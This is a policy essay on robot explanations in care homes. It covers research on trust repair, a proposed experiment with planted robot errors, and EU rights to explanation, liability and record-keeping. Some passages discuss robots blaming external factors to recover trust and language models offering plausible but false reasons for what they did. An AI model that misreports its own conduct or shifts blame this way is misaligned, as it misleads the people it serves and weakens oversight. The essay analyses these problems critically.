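*Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) found that people lost less trust in a robot when it followed a wrong plan, such as picking up the wrong object, than when it failed to carry out a sound one. To measure trust, the researchers showed people videos of a robot moving objects and then had them bet on either its success or a fair coin, with $2 of their pay at stake. Whatever the type of failure, people trusted the robot again once it succeeded. In the dining-room error, the robot also carried out a wrong plan as intended. One successful lunch service might restore the staff's confidence while the misreading remained in the software.

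### Repaired trust or lost scrutiny

Many designers want explanations to restore trust after a robot has upset someone. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* distinguishes mere explanations, which say why a robot acted, from justifications, which also say what norms and values the act upheld. In three experiments with 3,596 people, a robot had to break one norm to keep another. Justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored trust more than mere explanations did, even among people who thought the robot had made the wrong choice.

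This result is a success if the goal is for robots to state their norms. The robot was open about its priorities, and people who disagreed with it could see that it had a respectable reason. The result is less welcome if the main goal is contestability, because disapproval often leads people to complain, and complaints start reviews.

The same experiments are somewhat reassuring. The researchers conclude that people still blamed the robot for the particular act while trusting its general ability to decide, as a family can trust a nurse and still complain about something she did. But in the dining room, the robot has a mistaken belief about the resident, and people who approve of its norm may not think to check that belief.

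Earlier research found that people imagine hidden risks or bad intentions when a robot makes an oddly generous offer, such as a cookie with $2, without a good explanation. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch report that plausible explanations reduce this suspicion. Being wary of people who can't give a plausible reason is sensible because most of us struggle to invent one on the spot, but it protects us much less from a language model, which can always produce one.

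Some of the most effective ways to repair trust also direct attention away from the robot. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation experiment in which trust recovered best when the robot attributed its failure to external factors, and worst when it attributed the failure to its own integrity. A company that tuned its robot's explanations to maximise trust would therefore have a reason to make the robot blame external factors, such as trolleys in the corridor. This is another way to shift blame away from the people who built the robot. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) notes that apologies, explanations and promises become less effective as violations accumulate, and that a broken promise damages trust more than simpler repairs do. The care home should want this loss of trust if the robot keeps making the same mistake.

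We can't tell whether explanations have repaired trust or reduced scrutiny unless we know whether the robot was right each time. Suppose it leaves 100 tables in a week, 20 of them by mistake. The staff question 30 departures, of which 15 were mistakes and 15 were correct. The next week the robot starts justifying its departures. It makes the same numbers of departures and mistakes, but the staff question only 15. If all 15 are mistakes, the staff have questioned as many mistakes as before and made 15 fewer unnecessary checks. If only 3 are mistakes, another 12 residents have gone without help. A questionnaire about trust could give the same result in both weeks.

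### Who gets the least help

Participants in the driving experiment were mostly university students. They had instructions on how to recognise bad advice, and the clock stopped while they decided. Many of the people who will use care and school robots have none of these advantages.

Someone with dementia may not remember what she asked for before the robot arrived, and if she does, others may not believe her. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), participants had to decide what to do when a family healthcare robot contradicted human memory. They tended to trust the robot, and most often assumed the person had misremembered or overlooked something. They relied on it too much whether it communicated with low or high transparency. The bias would probably be stronger against someone with a dementia diagnosis. A clearer explanation wouldn't correct it unless people also gave the resident's own account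 a fair hearing.

Children may not know enough about the world to find a reason odd. A six-year-old might accept a remark about the weather as a sensible reason. Designers also tend to simplify explanations for children, and may remove the details a child could dispute. For example, if a school robot says, "I helped Sam first because you had finished", a child can reply that she hadn't. She couldn't tell what the robot got wrong if it said only, "I help everyone in turn".

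Time pressure affects the care worker more than the resident. Sotomi and colleagues' explanations took about 20 seconds on average to appear, and in one case more than 50, partly because the system ran on a small computer. By then the robot has left the table and the care worker has moved on. Time pressure is an even greater problem in emergencies. *When Robots Say No* mentions a simulated evacuation in which the timing of a robot's attempt to repair trust affected how many people followed it out of the building, though following the robot helps people only if it leads them the right way.

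The best argument for tailoring also concerns people who differ from the students. A sentence may be the best format for most of the students, but it is useless to someone who can't understand speech or read. Young and colleagues found that some sighted participants wanted exact distances and found frequent comments overwhelming. The two visually impaired participants preferred words like "near" and did not report being overloaded. Two people are too few to generalize from, but their responses show why blindfolded volunteers are a poor substitute for blind users. Fitting an explanation to what a person can perceive and follow could give them a chance of noticing an error that they would otherwise have no chance of noticing. The evidence for fitting it to their preferences is much weaker.

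### An experiment that could settle the matter

An experiment to settle this question would randomly assign people to a robot that gives no explanations, one that gives everyone the same explanation, or one that tailors its explanations. The standard explanation would have to be good, in plain words and in a form each person can see or hear. Kap found that tailoring beat random choice on some measures, as did Silva and colleagues, but a care home would not choose explanations at random. Everyone would also need the same way to object and the same staff to respond, so that any difference comes from the explanations.

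The robot would make a few planted errors among many correct acts. Some should be mistakes about a person, such as a misread gaze, and some should be errors in the user model, because a robot that tailors its explanations also uses that model to decide what to tell the user. Nothing should give the errors away, so the robot should state mistaken judgements as confidently as correct ones. The participants should include residents, some with dementia, and care workers on an ordinary shift. They or their representatives should agree in advance to a study in which the robot will sometimes be wrong. The errors have to be harmless, with a care worker ready to step in. A school would need its own version of the study.

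The researchers would count how many errors people noticed, how many they challenged and how many someone put right. An error counts as put right only if the resident gets the help she needed and the robot doesn't repeat the mistake at the next meal. They should also count how often people challenged the robot when it was right. They shouldn't ask during the meal whether anything went wrong, because the question would make people look for errors. Afterwards, they could show care workers recordings and let them bet small sums on whether the robot had been right, which would reveal doubts that nobody had voiced.

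Here is one possible set of results, with invented numbers:

| | No explanation | Same for everyone | Tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors noticed, out of 100 | 40 | 60 | 62 |
| Errors challenged | 25 | 45 | 30 |
| Errors put right | 15 | 30 | 20 |
| Correct acts challenged, out of 100 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Average satisfaction, from 1 to 7 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5.9 |

Tailored explanations would score higher in a satisfaction survey, even though people would notice just as many errors as with standard explanations and challenge fewer of them. If tailoring instead raised the number of corrected errors to 45, without more challenges to correct acts, that would strongly support Doğan and colleagues' claim about contestability. The effect might also differ between groups. If tailoring helped only people with poor hearing or limited speech, the home could adapt the form of its explanations to those needs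 and would not need a detailed user model for everyone else.

Such an experiment would need many more people than the earlier ones. If each person was shown one planted error, the researchers would need about 170 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share of errors noticed. Showing each person several errors would reduce that number. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) found no significant differences between its ways of teaching people how a robot behaves, and estimates that even its simpler comparison would have needed 20 to 40 people per group.

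The group without explanations is essential, although it is the group designers are most likely to leave out. If people correct no more errors with explanations than without them, the home would do better to have a care worker check every table the robot leaves.

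## Who must answer: legal rights, robot records and liability

If the resident notices the robot's mistake and objects, or a care worker objects for her, what happens next depends on whether anyone has a duty to respond. In the European Union, two laws may entitle her to an explanation, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act. A third, the new Product Liability Directive, entitles injured people to compensation. All three contain strong rights, but most apply only when there is a serious effect, and a robot that leaves a table may not cause one.

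### Is leaving a table a decision?

The GDPR regulates what organisations do with data about identifiable people. The home chooses why and how to use the resident's data, so she would send her requests to the home.

Article 22 gives her the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" her. An organisation may still make such decisions in some cases, including when she explicitly consents or a contract with her requires them. In those two cases, it must let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If Article 22 applied to the robot's departure, the home couldn't ignore her complaint.

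The dining room case fits several of the conditions. The GDPR's definition of profiling includes automated evaluation of someone's health, behaviour or movements, and the discomfort estimate fits that description well. No human took part when the robot left. According to a recital, part of the introductory text that courts use to interpret the articles, a decision "may include a measure", so a physical act might count as a decision.

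The requirement about the decision's effect is hard to meet. The recital's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. In guidelines they revised in 2018, European data-protection authorities look for a significant effect on someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices; a lasting impact; or exclusion or discrimination. A single departure almost certainly would not have such an effect.

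Months of early departures are a stronger case, because the resident gets less help with eating than her neighbours. But Article 22 refers to "a decision", and nobody decided that she should get less help. The harm comes from many small acts, and it is uncertain whether a court would treat them together as one decision.

The robot's records could affect the resident more than its departures do. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that this applies where a third party "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to make or end a contract. Suppose the robot's records show that the resident "declined help" at 12 of 20 lunches, and a manager removes mealtime assistance from her care plan. The manager made that decision,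 but if he relied heavily on the robot's figure, she could argue by analogy that the robot's assessment was itself the decision.

Even if Article 22 doesn't apply, Article 15 entitles her to a copy of the data about her, and Article 16 lets her have inaccurate data corrected. She doesn't have to show a significant effect for either, and the home normally has a month to reply. If she found the estimate of 0.66 in her file and asked for a correction, the home could answer that the figure accurately records what the software estimated, even if the estimate was wrong. If the robot deleted the reading after lunch, the home has no reading to copy. Without an automated decision under Article 22, she has no clear right to an explanation of the software's reasoning or to have a person review what the robot did.

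### What an explanation must contain

The leading ruling on explanations of automated decisions is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had found her uncreditworthy.

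The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must show her which of her data the agency used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and the complexity of the software does not excuse the agency from explaining.

Because the explanation must cover the procedure "actually applied", a reason that a language model composes afterwards satisfies this right, where it exists, only if it matches what the software did. A home can adapt the wording to the resident, and has reason to because the explanation must be intelligible, but it can't describe a more comforting procedure in place of the real one.

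The Court also suggested that telling someone how far a change in her data would have changed the result might be transparent enough. This is a counterfactual explanation, and Freiesleben and colleagues show that such explanations usually can't prove that a decision was wrong. The home might therefore give the resident a lawful explanation that doesn't help her win. She would do better to use her right to see the data as well, because a wrong gaze reading in her file could give her grounds for a reversal.

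Freiesleben and colleagues argue for a broader reading of the GDPR. In their view, the right to express a point of view should let people submit facts that the software ignored, and the right to an explanation may include testing the model with different inputs. But they acknowledge, quoting other scholars, that the regulation has "barely articulated" the right to contest. The 2025 ruling doesn't establish the rights they propose.

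Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data where this would reveal a company's trade secrets, but the Court of Justice ruled that such a blanket exclusion is incompatible with the GDPR. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as a dining-room recording of the resident that probably shows her neighbours too.

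The case is somewhat encouraging for the resident, because the Court answered the questions about automated decisions without discussing whether losing a €10 contract was serious enough. The delay is less encouraging, since an Austrian court had ruled in October 2019 that the agency had failed to explain its assessment properly, and the parties were still in court in February 2025 over what it had to tell her.

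### Emotion recognition under the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

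Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions in which a human plays a real part. If the manager cut the resident's mealtime help because of the robot's records, the resident wouldn't need to argue that the software had really made the decision. But Article 86 doesn't require anyone to reconsider the decision. A single departure from her table is also no more likely to qualify than it is under the GDPR.

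The right also depends on the type of system. Article 86 covers most of the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include emotion recognition. The Act defines this as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as data about their faces or behaviour. A detector that infers discomfort from a resident's gaze and expression probably qualifies. The supplier might argue that discomfort is a physical state, like pain or fatigue, which the Act's recitals place outside the definition. That argument is weak if the robot says it is giving her space, because people usually give someone space in response to her emotions. The supplier also couldn't use the exemption for Annex III systems that pose little risk, because it excludes systems that profile people.

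The same detector would usually be illegal in a school, because the Act bans systems that infer emotions in education and at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A care home is also a workplace, so a robot that is allowed to assess residents' feelings is generally not allowed to assess those of care workers.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) then delayed much of this. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Omnibus postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, along with most duties of their suppliers and deployers, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It kept emotion recognition among the high-risk uses and left Article 86 unchanged. Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, but it refers to a classification that doesn't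 apply yet, so the resident probably can't rely on it before December 2027.

She may not be able to rely on it afterwards either. The Act's high-risk rules will cover systems already on the market only if their designs change significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain that this exemption also covers new units of an old model. A home could therefore buy a robot in 2029 that is exempt because the supplier sold the first unit in 2027. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030, so residents of a municipal home might get protection that residents of a private home don't. Installing a new foundation model in a robot might count as a significant design change, but the supplier would have a reason to call it routine maintenance.

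Since August 2026, deployers of emotion recognition systems have also had to inform the people exposed to a system that it is operating. Those people include the man across the table, whom the robot may assess even if he never speaks to it. A sign at the dining-room door might be enough, but people wouldn't learn from it what the robot had concluded about them.

The table applies the two rights to four situations in the home, assuming that the AI Act's high-risk rules cover the robot.

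| What happens | Human review under Article 22 of the GDPR | Explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The robot leaves her table once | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |
| It leaves her early for months | Uncertain, because there is no single decision | Uncertain, for the same reason |
| Its user model keeps it from ever approaching her | Possible, but she may not know it happened | Possible, but she may not know it happened |
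| A manager cuts her mealtime help because of its records | Possible, if he relied heavily on them | Probably |

She may do better to involve an authority if the problem is a pattern of small acts. Anyone who believes that an organisation has broken the AI Act can complain to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces it. Under the text adopted by the European Parliament and Council, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, can obtain documentation through that authority. An equality body could use this power to investigate how the robot treats autistic residents, and no resident would have to prove a significant effect. The body may find little documentation before December 2027, when most duties to keep it begin.

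### When the robot injures someone

The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Robots sold earlier remain under the 1985 rules. Under the new directive, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it wasn't negligent.

The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs inside the robot or online. The maker of a defective component can be liable as well as the robot's manufacturer, and this could include the company behind the foundation model. This deals with part of the supply-chain problem, because the companies can't defeat a claim merely by blaming one another. If a defect comes from an update, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, the manufacturer can't escape liability by arguing that the robot was safe when it left the factory. The home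 usually isn't liable under the directive unless it has substantially modified the robot.

Suppose the robot turns away from the table, knocks the resident over and breaks her hip. She has to prove that the robot was defective, that she was injured and that the defect caused the injury. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible. It can also require the manufacturer to present that evidence in an understandable form.

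The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the robot broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the injury. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the resident may only have to show that a defect, or its causal link to her injury, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions. In judging whether the robot was defective, the court also considers the needs of its intended users, since a turning speed that is safe around warehouse staff may not be safe around frail residents.

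These rights are much stronger than those the resident had when the robot merely left. They also protect bystanders, since anyone the robot injures can claim. But the directive covers only death and injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use professionally. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss are not grounds for a claim by themselves. If the resident goes without help at lunch but is unhurt, she has no claim under the directive.

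If she chokes on food she couldn't cut, she has an injury, but its cause is open to dispute. The manufacturer would say that the robot did nothing to her and that the home should have had a care worker nearby. The robot's sentence might help her answer that argument, because it suggests that the robot left after misreading her rather than because someone had called it to another table.

Other laws fill some of the gaps. The GDPR allows compensation for non-material harm, such as distress, if an organisation breaches the regulation. The Court of Justice has held that the harm need not reach any minimum level of seriousness, but the person must prove she suffered it. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier to sue over AI-related harm caused by someone's fault, but withdrew it in 2025. The resident would therefore depend on national law for most claims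 against the home.

Her contract with the home may be more useful to her than any of the laws on AI. If the home promised to help her eat, it has broken that promise whether a robot or a person left the table. She can say that nobody cut up her food without knowing how the discomfort detector works.

### When the explanation itself is false

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows how a company can be liable for what its software tells people. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the same site, didn't allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

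British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for itself. It found that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot, and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal also rejected the claim that Moffatt should have checked the other page. He won about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

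The ruling doesn't bind courts in Europe, or even other courts in Canada, but its reasoning applies naturally to a robot that a care home has chosen to let speak for it. If the robot tells a resident that her soup contains no nuts and she then has an allergic reaction to nuts in it, the home shouldn't be able to blame the robot.

When a robot gives a false reason for its own behaviour, the reason is harder to challenge in this way. Moffatt won because he relied on the false statement and lost money. If the robot tells the resident's daughter, "Your mother wanted to be alone," the daughter may go home early, but she suffers no loss that a court can easily measure. Moffatt also had a screenshot, whereas a spoken sentence leaves no evidence unless the robot stores it. Any stored record would be held by the home, the party it could be used against.

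### What robots record, and for whom

The robotics researchers Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store the robot's sensor data and internal state so that investigators could find out why an accident happened. In 2022 they and two colleagues published a draft open standard for social robots, which extends the idea to near misses. The recorder in that draft stores what the robot sensed, how it moved and which control decisions it made.

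The engineering body IEEE has also published the final version of its transparency standard, IEEE 7001. In the draft that Winfield and colleagues described, the lower levels for end users require only documents and training. Higher levels require a robot to explain its latest action and to answer questions about what it would do in a given situation. At the top level, the robot must continuously adapt its explanations to the user. For investigators, the draft provides for a recorder instead. Each audience has its own scale, so a robot could score 5 for users and 0 for investigators.

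The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically. Suppliers and deployers will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. For Annex III systems, these duties start in December 2027.

| Record | What it stores | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Winfield and Jirotka's ethical black box | Sensor data and the robot's internal state | Accident investigators |
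| Draft standard for social robots | Sensor data, movements and control decisions | Investigators of accidents and near misses |
| IEEE 7001 | Depends on the level chosen for each audience | Users get explanations, investigators get recordings |
| AI Act logs | Events that help to identify risks and monitor the system | The supplier, the deployer and the authorities |

None of these records is mainly for the resident, which is reasonable for raw sensor data she couldn't interpret. But a flight recorder is useful because the law requires airlines to carry it and lets independent investigators read it. The two proposed black boxes and the IEEE standard are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, and few countries have investigators for incidents such as a robot leaving a lunch table.

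The records also differ in what prompts people to investigate them. An accident or near miss is usually obvious, but when the robot leaves the resident, nothing appears to have gone wrong. Unless somebody complains, the home may delete the data on schedule. At first, therefore, a right to have the record preserved would help her more than a right to read it.

### Who gets a driverless car's ticket

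In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn, but they couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver. Since July 2026, a California law has let officers give the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which the manufacturer must report to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The department can restrict or suspend the company's permit to operate, though the notice itself isn't a fine.

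This provides the parts of an accountability relation that are missing in the dining room. The manufacturer is the actor, the department is the forum, and the manufacturer can lose its business in the state. The department had already suspended Cruise's permits in 2023, partly because it concluded that Cruise had misrepresented safety information about what its vehicle did.

California also requires autonomous vehicles to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, in a form that cannot be altered. The data must be kept for three years. The July 2026 law adds a two-way voice link that lets emergency officials near the vehicle speak to a remote human operator. These duties apply whether or not the car can explain its actions to its passenger.

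A care home can't copy this system exactly. Traffic law defines which turns are illegal, and a police officer can see one happen and read the number plate. No rule specifies how long a robot must wait at the table of someone who looks away, and a recorder that saves data only after a collision would miss nearly everything in the resident's complaint. But two features would transfer well. A care inspectorate could send notices about a robot directly to its supplier and have the power to stop the supplier from selling it. And every robot could have a button that connects people to a human with the authority to act.

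### A complaint with no record to attach to

Records and complaints complement each other only if someone can match a complaint to the right record. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examines whether designers of AI agents make this possible. An agent is software that carries out tasks, such as changing a booking, without a person approving every step. The study analysed 46 research papers and 17 other public documents, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks.

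They looked for a path from permission to act, through the action and its record, to a way of challenging the action and repairing its effects. Forty documents clearly described the tools an agent uses to act, and 37 clearly described monitoring or traces of its actions. Only six clearly placed a check before a consequential action, and two clearly described how to undo or repair its effects. One clearly described how a person could challenge an action and obtain a review, but that document covered contestable AI in general, not a working agent.

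Another 28 documents mentioned some form of challenge, such as a feedback form with no documented review, but gave too little detail. The figures don't show how many agents people can challenge in practice, because the researchers chose documents that described systems in unusual detail, one person did the main coding, and companies may have complaint procedures they don't publish. They do suggest that designers write far more about recording what an agent did than about what happens when someone objects to it.

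Shi and DiFranzo are especially concerned about people who never chose to use the agent. If an agent cancels another passenger's flight, that passenger may not know that software was involved and may have no access to its interface or logs. Thirty of the documents clearly acknowledged effects on such people but usually offered them no procedure.

The man across the table is in this position. If the robot films him, he can ask for the data about himself, but he generally has no right to the resident's data, including the estimate that made the robot leave her. This protects her privacy, but it also means he can't prove what he saw. If the robot was on its way to him and turned back to help her, the delay affected him too, but the robot may log the whole event under her name, so a search for his data might find nothing.

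The researchers suggest giving each audience its own view of one record, all linked by the same action identifier. An affected bystander might see only the action that involved him, the authority for it, the responsible organisation and how to seek a correction. Whenever the robot abandons a task, it could show the time and a reference number on its screen. The man could then report "number 212" without knowing anything about the resident, and a reviewer could find the event and check who else it affected.

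### Do users still need explanations?

With good records and strict liability, a home might seem to need no explanations from its robot. If investigators can read the robot's sensor data and rerun its software, they don't need it to say "I am giving you space". Courts can order disclosure, and a manufacturer that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to build a safer robot even if no user understands it. A pleasant explanation may even discourage complaints. On this view, the home would do more good by spending its money on a recorder and a complaints officer than on tailoring explanations.

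The opposite view is that people can't use their rights if they don't understand what happened. Farooq and Iqbal (2025), in *Towards Transparent Ethical AI*, argue that transparency makes it possible to trace a robot's decisions and assign responsibility for them. They offer no data, and tracing decisions depends mostly on records. The Court of Justice argues more convincingly that the right to contest an automated decision doesn't fully protect people who can't understand the reasons for it before they contest it.

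*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* argues that explanations matter even when they don't help anyone win a case. People accept power over them partly because they get reasons they can understand, so even an accurate decision looks arbitrary without them. The paper also accepts substitutes where a system can't explain every decision. An organisation could publish stable principles in plain language, write short letters of reasons when the consequences are serious, and guarantee a second look. A care home could do all of this without tailoring anything its robot says.

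The case against explanations is strongest for serious injuries. Someone with a broken hip knows that something went wrong, and the law gives her access to much better evidence than the robot's account. The case is weakest for small harms such as a missed lunch, which nobody investigates and product liability doesn't cover. The resident may not realise that software judged her feelings unless the robot tells her. Explanations therefore add most for small harms, because the law currently offers residents the least help with them and the home is most free to ignore complaints.

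Even in a serious case, an explanation can help someone obtain evidence. The resident has to make her claim plausible before a court will order disclosure, and one fact she can present is the robot's statement that it left because she seemed uncomfortable. For this purpose, the robot has to store the explanation, which must be true and specific but doesn't have to suit her personality.

The home can also use its contract with residents to create the duty that the law leaves out. It could promise that whenever someone questions the robot's behaviour, the home will preserve the record, have a named person review it and reply within, say, three days. The robot could then end its explanation with "This is number 212, and Maria has to answer you by Friday." If Maria doesn't answer, the resident can complain that the home broke its contract, which is much easier to prove than a mistake in the robot's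 software.
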